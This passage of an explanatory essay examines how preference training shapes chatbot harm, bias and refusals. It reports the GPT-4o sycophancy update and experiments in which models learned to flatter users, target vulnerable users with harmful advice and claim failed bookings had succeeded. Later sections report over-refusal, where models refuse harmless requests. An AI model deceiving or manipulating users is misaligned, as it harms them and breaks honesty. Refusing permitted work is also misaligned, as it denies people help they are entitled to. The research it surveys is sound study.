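where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rewrite the average using $\pi^*$. It becomes $\beta \ln Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, so the average is highest when the divergence is zero, which means $\pi = \pi^*$. In words, ideal preference training multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Real training only moves towards this end point.

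DPO has the same end point but skips the reward model. Rearranging the solution expresses the difference between two answers' scores through the old and new probabilities, and DPO puts that expression straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. *BiasGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting bias, gives the resulting loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right),$$

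where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula.

### A harmful answer that starts at 1%

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the starting model gives the harmful one 1% of the time. Let $\beta$ be 0.25.

If raters score the harmful answer 1 point below the alternative, training multiplies its odds by $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018. After rescaling, its probability falls, as intended, from 1% to 0.00018/(0.99 + 0.00018), or about 0.02%. But raters might score the harmful answer 0.5 points higher than the alternative, perhaps because it is more useful to a person who asked for something dangerous. Training then multiplies its odds by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and its probability rises to about 7%. If raters do not notice the harm and score both answers equally, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

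These gaps in score represent fairly mild opinions. A lead of 0.5 means that raters choose the harmful answer 62% of the time, which is enough to make it seven times as common. In general, training raises the raters' odds to the power of $1/\beta$, which here is the fourth power. A smaller $\beta$ amplifies a preference much more, and OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT, the model discussed next. At that value, the formula would take a harmful answer that raters preferred only 55% of the time from 1% to over 99%. Actual training stops well short of that, and OpenAI's procedure included a further term that the formula leaves out, but small errors in the scores can still have large effects.

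### InstructGPT

In 2022 OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which is still one of the clearest statements of the objective view. They note that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token on a web page, which differs from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". They therefore call the language-modelling objective "misaligned" and blame it for toxic text, biased text and made-up facts. If they are right, a better objective should reduce all three.

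OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked the resulting model's answers. A contractor ranked four to nine answers per prompt, yielding 6 to 36 comparisons, and the reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained the chatbot to score well on the reward model, subject to the penalty described above, and mixed in some ordinary pretraining to keep it from getting worse at other tasks. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time.

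To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread about evenly from harmless to toxic. They tested each model with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with one to be as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the largest models' average Perspective API scores; lower scores mean less toxic output.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | Sample answers only | InstructGPT |
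|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Preference training mostly taught InstructGPT to follow instructions. Without an instruction, it was about as toxic as GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, it scored 16% lower than GPT-3 on toxicity and, by the paper's count, produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. When instructed to be offensive, it scored 40% higher. The instructions barely affected GPT-3, whose scores varied by at most 0.054, compared with 0.204 for InstructGPT.

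The middle column makes it harder to credit human approval with the improvement. The model trained only on sample answers had the lowest toxicity without an instruction and nearly the lowest with the instruction to be respectful. Raters liked its answers least, so Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it may have scored well by writing very short or degenerate continuations.

The guidelines explain much of this pattern. Contractors producing training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness first because they are "what we really care about". A contractor who followed the training guidelines would tend to reward an offensive answer to a request for one, which is the 7% case in the example above. Ouyang and colleagues call obedience to harmful instructions perhaps the model's greatest limitation.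 They left refusals to later work because what the model should refuse depends on where a customer uses it. Some customers want toxic text, for instance to train a toxicity classifier.

The new objective did not clearly reduce bias. Ouyang and colleagues used two sets of paired sentences, such as a mechanic telling a customer that "he" or "she" had finished a repair. They used entropy to measure how evenly a model divided its probability between the two versions. An even split scores 1 bit, and the 90–10 split from the earlier nurse example would score 0.47. On the set about gender and occupations, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. On the broader set, they averaged 0.410 and 0.413. Instructing InstructGPT to be respectful made its splits less even, with averages of 0.696 on the first set and 0.243 on the second.

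Lower entropy means that a model is more certain, but it could favour either sentence. A model that always made the mechanic a woman would look just as biased on this measure as one that never did. Ouyang and colleagues say that the instructed models seem surer of their choices whether or not those choices are stereotypical. The result therefore shows that the model remained far from neutral after training that made it much more popular with raters, but not that the respectful instruction strengthened stereotypes.

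### Paid raters and users

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the approval of contractors it had selected and instructed. They took a screening test on recognising sensitive text, followed written guidelines and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat, so their choices partly reflected OpenAI's rules. Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as aligned to the preferences of the contractors and the researchers rather than to human values in general. Even with the guidelines, pairs of contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons had a single rater.

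Unlike paid raters, users who click a thumbs-up have no guidelines and often have a stake in the answer. They may like an answer because it agrees with them or cheers them up, and they click before any bad consequences appear. They also can't always see what a chatbot has done. Paid raters can be wrong in all these ways too, but flattery aimed at the person who wrote the prompt has less effect on a stranger paid to grade the answer.

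In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good sense. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

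The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data, and OpenAI has published no experiment that separates their effects. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that the update relied too heavily on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper who has since left OpenAI, called it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all, in a comment quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

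OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy, but its release process didn't test for it. The update did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, as would be expected if the fault was that the model pleased people too much. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and released it. The company has since said that it will treat problems of behaviour as reasons to block a release, as it does with other safety risks. The case is consistent with both views of harmful output, because the added reward was a poor objective and a separate test might have caught the result.

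### Training against simulated users

A company's account of its own mistake can't establish what rewarding user approval does by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, another language model produced the users' ratings, and the researchers trained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations.

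There were four kinds of conversation. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings if it supported them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see this. The other two involved advice on risky choices and questions about politics.

At the start, the model behaved acceptably except in some of its advice on risky choices. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Larger models from a different family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

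Williams and colleagues built these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often real users would do so. In a second, more realistic experiment, they made only 2% of the therapist's users "gameable", meaning harmful methods could win good ratings from them, and had the rest rate harmful advice poorly. The model learned to distinguish the groups using descriptions of the users' characters. It encouraged harmful behaviour among the gameable users and gave the others proper advice.

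The solution formula predicts this, because the score depends on the prompt as well as the answer. Suppose the harmful answer from the earlier example starts at 1% for everyone, and that 2% of users score it 0.5 points above the alternative while the others score it 1 point below. Ideal training raises its frequency to about 7% for the first group and lowers it to about 0.02% for the second. The average across all users falls to about 0.16%. A developer who looked only at that average would see an 84% improvement, although the most vulnerable users had become seven times as likely to get harmful advice.

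Standard tests often missed this behavior too. RealToxicityPrompts scores often did not change after the training, even when every user was gameable, and with 2% gameable users there was no difference from the original model. This is unsurprising for a toxicity test, since a chatbot can use very friendly language to encourage a person to take drugs.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding conventional safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Having another model veto harmful conversations before training often helped, but it backfired with the bookings. The model stopped lying about failures and began talking users out of their trips instead, which was harder for the vetoing model to recognise as harmful.

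They expect some of the same manipulation to work on paid raters. But the chatbot usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### Competing for an audience

A shopper who picks one of two advertisements is giving approval, like a user who rates a therapist, but the shopper's choice also makes one seller lose. El and Zou (2025) studied this kind of competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two models with about 8 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds. For each product, candidate or story, the audience chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the winner. In a second version,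 they also trained the model to predict what the audience members thought of both messages.

El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check new messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages with each kind before training and after the second version.

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
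| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Harm increased in nine of the ten pairs. The most widely quoted figure is the 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which for Qwen meant a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's rate for the same harm fell by more than a quarter. Most of the other changes are small in absolute terms, though they could matter to a company that sends millions of advertisements. (The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.)

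The simulated audience seems to reflect real tastes to some extent. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, and the people chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

It is less certain that winning approval caused the harm, because the comparison is between trained and untrained models. Any further training on the model's own messages might have had some of the same effect. One result suggests this. After the simpler version of the training, Qwen's pitches won only 50.08% of their contests with the untrained model's, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Training on messages picked at random would help separate the two explanations.

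### Human vices and flattery

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed that each training method produces its own kind of misbehaviour. A model that imitates text, in pretraining or by copying sample answers, can pick up any human vice in that text. His main example is the 2023 Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which he says had only this kind of training. It picked fights, expressed jealousy and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. He argues that training on human approval instead produces flattery, citing the GPT-4o update. Rewards from an automatic checker, such as a program that tests code, lead a model to satisfy the check by any available means, and rewards from another language model lead it to trick that model.

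Byrnes says that he relies on other people's reports and that one model can show several of these faults at once. He still thinks one can ask which training stage any recognisable misbehaviour came from, since a model with random settings would produce only gibberish. On this account, Yuanbao's insults came from imitation, because hardly anyone gives a good rating to a chatbot that insults them by telling them to get lost.

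The proposal fits the evidence on users fairly well, because GPT-4o and the models in Williams and colleagues' experiments mostly told people what they wanted to hear. It also explains why toxicity tests missed the problem. One reader objected that imitation doesn't explain why Sydney was so much worse than other models of its time, which had also learned from human text. Differences in the sample answers could be responsible, but that is a guess.

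InstructGPT's offensive output is hard to trace to a single stage of training. When instructed to use offensive language, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did. The language itself must have come largely from web text, since contractors are unlikely to have written thousands of insults as sample answers. The increased readiness to use it came from later training that rewarded helpfulness. The solution formula includes both causes because it multiplies an answer's old probability, which comes from imitation, by the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, which comes from approval. No score could have raised the probability of an insult if web text had left it at zero, but consistently low ratings would have made the insult rarer.

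El and Zou's experiment also spans Byrnes's categories, because they used the ordinary imitation loss but trained on messages that an audience had approved. Byrnes accepts that such cases exist, and says that a model trained to copy the output of a ruthless system could become ruthless too. So the kind of fault that appears depends on who chose the training text and what they were choosing for, as well as on the loss formula.

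### Whether approval is to blame for stereotypes

None of the user experiments measured stereotypes. El and Zou's five checks do not include them, and Williams and colleagues looked at flattery, manipulation and lies. A person might well reward a chatbot for agreeing with a prejudice, but agreeing with it is different from bringing it up unprompted.

In the nurse example, a pretrained model writes "she" 90% of the time. Raters who see one story at a time have no reason to mark down a female nurse or a male one. If the scores are equal, preference training leaves the 90% unchanged. With $\beta$ at 0.25, raters who preferred the female nurse in only 52% of comparisons would raise her share to about 92.5%. Reaching an even split would require raters to prefer the male nurse in 63% of comparisons. Unprejudiced raters with no preference about a nurse's gender would not do that, so the chatbot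 would keep the stereotype it had learned from the web.

Actual reward models are biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares the scores that reward models give to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations that both fit the context. Of 16 reward models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and 12 the occupational one, and none preferred the anti-stereotype in either category. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype. The paper attributes this to current preference data, which it says counteract racial and religious stereotypes but not gender or occupational ones. This seems plausible, since a rater is more likely to notice a racial stereotype than an assumption about a nurse's gender.

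These scores could strengthen a chatbot's gender stereotypes, but they don't show that people's approval is the source. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The reward model may therefore favour the female nurse because of what it learned from the web, regardless of the raters' preferences. It may also carry over other biases, including one against certain dialects. Comparing the reward model's scores with the raters' own choices on the same pairs would settle whether the gender stereotypes come from the raters.

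*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) provides more direct evidence by measuring how often a model agrees with stereotypical statements. Agreement rose from under 40% before the later stages of training to over 80% after them, whether the last stage was DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model. The paper suggests sycophancy as the explanation, since the training data rewarded helpfulness and a helpful model tends to agree with the user. But most of the increase came when the model learned to imitate sample answers, before any training on comparisons. Human approval could have caused that part of the increase only indirectly, if the sample answers were themselves agreeable. The test measures agreement with someone else's claim, so its results may not apply to a model writing a story.

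*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measures bias in one open model, Olmo-3-7B, after each of four training stages. Bias was 17.8% after pretraining and roughly doubled after training on sample answers. Preference training (DPO) and a final stage of training with automatic checks each increased it further. The part the paper calls deep was 9.8% after pretraining and hardly changed afterwards, while the shallow part kept growing. If stereotypes about groups behave like the biases measured here, preference training adds to a problem that earlier stages created and leaves its most persistent part in place.

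Preference training can also reduce stereotypes if the comparisons favor less stereotyped answers. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) describes DPO training designed to remove bias. On questions that gave too little information to decide between two groups, the bias score (zero is ideal) fell from 10.02 to 6.25 for a Qwen model and from 5.65 to 3.42 for a Llama model. The same method accompanied a rise in agreement with stereotypes in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, so the difference must lie largely in which answers the training data favored. Developers can reward harmlessness in the same way, but someone first has to decide what counts as harm.

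The evidence that training on approval causes harm is therefore good for flattery and for harmful advice given to people who want it, but much weaker for stereotypes. Raters won't correct a skew they don't notice, and the largest measured increases in stereotyping came from training models to imitate sample answers. Finkley and colleagues' animal stories could provide a better test. Olmo's developers have released the model from each training stage, so a researcher could give all four versions the same story openings and count the pronouns each one uses.

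## Building harmlessness into the training objective

InstructGPT wrote abuse on request partly because OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first. The obvious correction is to reward harmlessness as well. Developers have tried several ways of doing this, which differ in how much they separate harmlessness from helpfulness.

Most attempts to build harmlessness into the training objective start from a definition by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they called a system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Their harmless assistant politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, takes care with consequential advice, and is never offensive or discriminatory, even through subtext or bias. Harmlessness therefore covers both help with bomb-making and stereotypes about nurses. They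 accepted that "the best AI behavior will involve a compromise between" the three aims. They also left the definition of harm partly to whoever deploys the system, because what counts as harmful varies between cultures and situations.

### One score for both

The next year, many of the same researchers built this into training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with a task and chose the better of two answers at each step. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" meant. They then trained a single reward model on both sets, so the chatbot learned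 from one score.

The two goals conflicted badly. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on the harmlessness ones, which means it had learned the wrong preference for them, and the reverse was also true. A full, detailed answer is usually the better response to a request for a recipe but not to a request for a way to rob a bank.

Training on a mixture largely solved this, especially in large models. When Bai and colleagues weighted harmlessness ten times as heavily as helpfulness in the loss, instead of equally, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models may first identify the type of request and then score the answer accordingly. If so, a model that outputs a single score can learn something like the rule "be helpful unless the request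 is harmful" without anyone writing it down.

Many early versions of the chatbots trained on this score gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because harmlessness is much easier to learn than helpfulness. A model can score very well on harmlessness by saying it can't answer, but being helpful takes skill. The data made this worse because crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful answer, so after the first exchange their conversations contained hardly any good responses to harmful requests. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator" that would explain what was wrong with a harmful request and perhaps talk the person out of it. Training on more requests for ordinary help brought a partial improvement.

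Harmlessness training of this kind did little to reduce stereotypes. The trained models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group, but their gender biases still closely tracked those of the underlying language model.

### Two reward models

Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (2023) attributes this choice to the difficulty of getting a single reward model to do well on both. It reports that the safety model agreed with Meta's annotators on 64.5% of safety comparisons, and the helpfulness model on 62.8%. On helpfulness comparisons, the safety model agreed 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%.

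Those averages include many pairs that the annotators themselves could hardly tell apart. Where they had called one answer significantly better, the safety model agreed with them on 94.3% of safety comparisons, against 89.9% for the helpfulness model. On helpfulness the gap was wider, at 64.6% and 80.7%. So the safety model was a poor judge of helpfulness, but the helpfulness model was nearly as good a judge of safety. (The separation was also incomplete, because Meta put some safety data into the helpfulness model's training and 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's.)

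Separate reward models for helpfulness and harm produce two scores, but reinforcement learning maximises a single number. Developers therefore have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. The simplest way is to multiply the harm score by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the helpfulness score.

### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a method from Peking University, replaces the fixed weight with a limit. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Ranking the two qualities separately made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% of single overall preferences.

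A limit on harm also requires a harm score with a meaningful zero. Comparisons between answers can't determine where zero falls, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Dai and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss for each answer, $-\ln\sigma(s\,c)$, where $c$ is the harm score and $s$ is $+1$ if the crowdworker called the answer harmful and $-1$ if not. This pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

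Dai and colleagues wanted the most helpful model whose every answer scored zero or less. They thought reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they limited the average instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the problem with the usual KL penalty included:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau.$$

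Here $r$ is the helpfulness score, $\tau$ is the limit, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's own answers. The standard way to solve such a problem is to charge a price $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of average harm above the limit. This gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - \tau\big).$$

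Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the chatbot under the current penalty for harm. The second raises the penalty if average harm is above the limit, or lowers it if average harm is below it.

Now hold $\lambda$ fixed and collect the terms:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \lambda\tau.$$

The last term is a constant, so training can't affect it. The rest is ordinary preference training with a single reward, helpfulness minus weighted harm ($r - \lambda c$). The ideal solution has the usual form with this reward in the exponent, $\pi \propto \pi_0\, e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$.

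The connection also runs the other way. The averages of $r$ and $c$ are linear in the model's probabilities and the KL penalty is convex. As long as some model meets the limit with room to spare, there is therefore a price at which the best model for the single reward is also the best model under the limit. A developer who knew that price in advance could drop the limit and get the same chatbot. (This holds for an ideal procedure that can set every probability freely, and real networks only approximate it.)

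This is compatible with Dai and colleagues' experiments, even though their method beat all seven fixed weights they tried. The weights were 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, so a good value could lie between two of them. Their multiplier also changed during training, which may help a real network even if it makes no difference to the ideal solution. The limit still has a practical advantage, because a developer can say how much harm is acceptable, whereas the right weight depends on the arbitrary scales of two reward models.

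After three rounds of the full method, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' own test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. Part of the improvement came from new red-teaming prompts that the researchers added in the second and third rounds. Dai and colleagues say that developers should also check the model's inputs and outputs.

A limit on the average score can still allow harmful answers. With a limit of zero, nine harmless answers that score $-1$ each offset one harmful answer that scores $+9$. The average may also exceed the limit, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* offers no formal guarantee against this. According to Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, penalty methods in general often enforce their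 limits weakly or oscillate around them.

### When no weight works

In the following invented example, no weighted sum of helpfulness and harm scores favors both refusing a dangerous request and answering a harmless medical question. A refusal always scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harm. A full answer to the dangerous request scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for harm. A full answer to the medical question scores 3 for helpfulness, but the harm model wrongly gives it a harm score of 2.

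| Response | Helpfulness | Harm score | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the dangerous request | 5 | 3 | $5 - 3\lambda$ |
| Answer the medical question | 3 | 2 | $3 - 2\lambda$ |
| Refuse either one | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The chatbot should refuse the dangerous request, which requires $5 - 3\lambda < 1$, or a weight above 4/3. It should answer the medical question, which requires $3 - 2\lambda > 1$, or a weight below 1. No weight satisfies both conditions. Below 1, training favours answering both requests, and above 4/3 it favours refusing both. Between 1 and 4/3 it favours the worst combination, answering the dangerous request and refusing the medical question. The KL penalty affects how far training shifts the odds between answering and refusing, but not the direction, so it doesn't change these thresholds.

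A limit on average harm has the same weakness. Suppose the two requests are equally common, the limit is 1, and there is no KL penalty. A chatbot that answered only the medical question would meet the limit exactly, with an average helpfulness of 2. One that refused every medical question and answered the dangerous request two thirds of the time would also meet the limit, with an average helpfulness of 2.33. Training under this limit would therefore favour dangerous answers, because they provide more helpfulness per unit of harm.

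A cap on each answer's harm score does work. With a cap of 2, the chatbot has to refuse the dangerous request, however helpful the answer would have been, but can still answer the medical question. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) moves toward such a cap by counting an answer as safe only if its own harm score is zero or less.

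A cap on harm doesn't require a separate objective. It can be written as a single reward that equals helpfulness when the harm score is 2 or less and a huge negative number otherwise. Under a cap, unlike a weighted sum, no amount of helpfulness can make up for exceeding the limit. Treating harm as "separate" can therefore mean ruling out certain trade-offs, as well as using separate labels and data. A limit on average harm rules out no trade-offs within individual answers. It still lets helpfulness make up for harm, and mainly provides a way to set the weight on harm.

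Caps also have drawbacks. This cap works only because the harm model, despite its mistakes, gave the dangerous answer a higher harm score than the medical answer. If it had given the medical answer 3.5, no cap would have helped. Harm below the cap also carries no penalty, so the chatbot would choose an answer with a harm score of 1.9 over a harmless one that was very slightly less helpful.

The example also depends on a labelling error. If the harm model had correctly given the medical answer a 0, any weight above 4/3 would have produced the right behaviour in both cases.

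### Written rules

One way to reduce such errors is to tell the judge more precisely what to look for. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, then trains it to be harmless by replacing human judgments about harm with feedback from a language model that follows written principles. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) wanted to control exactly which requests a chatbot refuses, and in what tone. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, they object that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the judging model a lot of discretion.

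When users asked about self-harm, some human annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting a preference like that usually means collecting new labels, whereas a written rule only needs editing.

Mu and colleagues broke their policy into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, that it refuses, or that it criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward is then

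$$R = r + \sum_i w_i \phi_i,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary helpfulness score, $\phi_i$ are mostly these probabilities, and $w_i$ are weights. To set the weights, the researchers generated answers of known quality, such as a perfect refusal, a judgmental one and an answer containing the forbidden material, and fitted the weights so that the scores put them in the right order. People had to label only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine their instructions to the grading model.

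This is a weighted sum, but it avoids the problem in the example because the rules depend on the request. Some requests call for a brief refusal, some for a sympathetic one, and others for an answer, in which case a refusal loses points. The policy deliberately includes harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a request to classify hateful text.

The chatbot trained with rules scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness. One trained with human safety feedback scored 91.7, below the 95.8 of a baseline trained only for helpfulness. The human-feedback model was about as safe as the one trained with rules, so most of the points it lost must have come from refusing harmless requests. Training with rules requires a capable grader. The largest grading model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no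 question.

The rules have to come from outside the method. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already deliberated and agreed on a policy, and they leave its design out of scope. Like Korbak and colleagues' labelling of pretraining text, the method is consistent with both views of harmful output.

### Grading the answer

Rules about which requests to refuse can be unreliable because the same request can look innocent or suspicious depending on its wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example involving o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly blunter.

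OpenAI's alternative, safe completions, grades the answer instead of the request. One reward model gives the answer a safety score $s$ from 0 to 1, with 0 for a serious policy violation and intermediate values for minor ones. Another gives it a helpfulness score $h$ from 0 to 1. The reward is their product, $r = h \cdot s$, so a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still score well if it explains itself and offers a safe alternative. This is close to the hostage negotiator behavior that Bai and colleagues wanted.

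A product can solve the earlier example with a single reward. Divide the helpfulness scores by 5, so that they become 1 for the dangerous answer, 0.6 for the medical answer and 0.2 for a refusal. Then let the safety score fall steadily from 1 at no harm to 0 at a harm score of 3.5. The dangerous answer earns 1 × 0.14 = 0.14, which is less than the 0.2 for refusing, and the medical answer earns 0.6 × 0.43 = 0.26, which is more. (The result is the same wherever the safety score reaches zero between harm scores of 3 and 3.75.)

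To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They sampled four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It was slightly less safe when users plainly wanted help with illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

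Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two models on requests about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs, and the refusal model's in 30%. The differences were larger between GPT-5, which had the new training, and o3. Among unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 is also a newer and more capable model, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the training method.

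The request still matters under this method. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the policy requires the model to refuse even information it would give to anyone else. The policy also has to define the boundary between general information and real help with wrongdoing. For instance, a question about the most effective methods of car theft may get only a broad overview.

It is harder to say what developers use in 2026, because the methods and trade-offs behind proprietary systems "remain largely undisclosed", according to *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026). Beam's developers trained a second model for safety, which is a more literal separation than any of these reward designs. Academic work has followed the move away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on answers that include an explanation and suggest safer options. Its own method keeps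 the model's decision to refuse but makes the refusal more useful.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Some of it may come from the training data rather than from a real conflict between helpfulness and safety. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the Helpful and Harmless dataset, a set of comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected and Anthropic released. Developers have used the dataset to train more than 200 models.

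The auditors read about 4,200 conversations in which crowdworkers had preferred the final answer as the less harmful one. Only 11.8% of these answers refused on safety grounds or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but crowdworkers had preferred them because the alternative was worse. Some of the crowdworkers' attempts to provoke the model were also innocuous, such as one that asked what it would write in alphabet soup. Meta had a similar problem with Llama 2, since both answers were unsafe in 35% of its safety comparisons.

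Chehbouni and colleagues then used DPO to train three small, older models on the dataset and tested them on XSTest, a set of dangerous prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons refused at most 1.4% of the dangerous prompts and 0.13% of the harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts the models refused after training on the full dataset and after training on a version without prompts that mentioned groups such as Muslims or young people.

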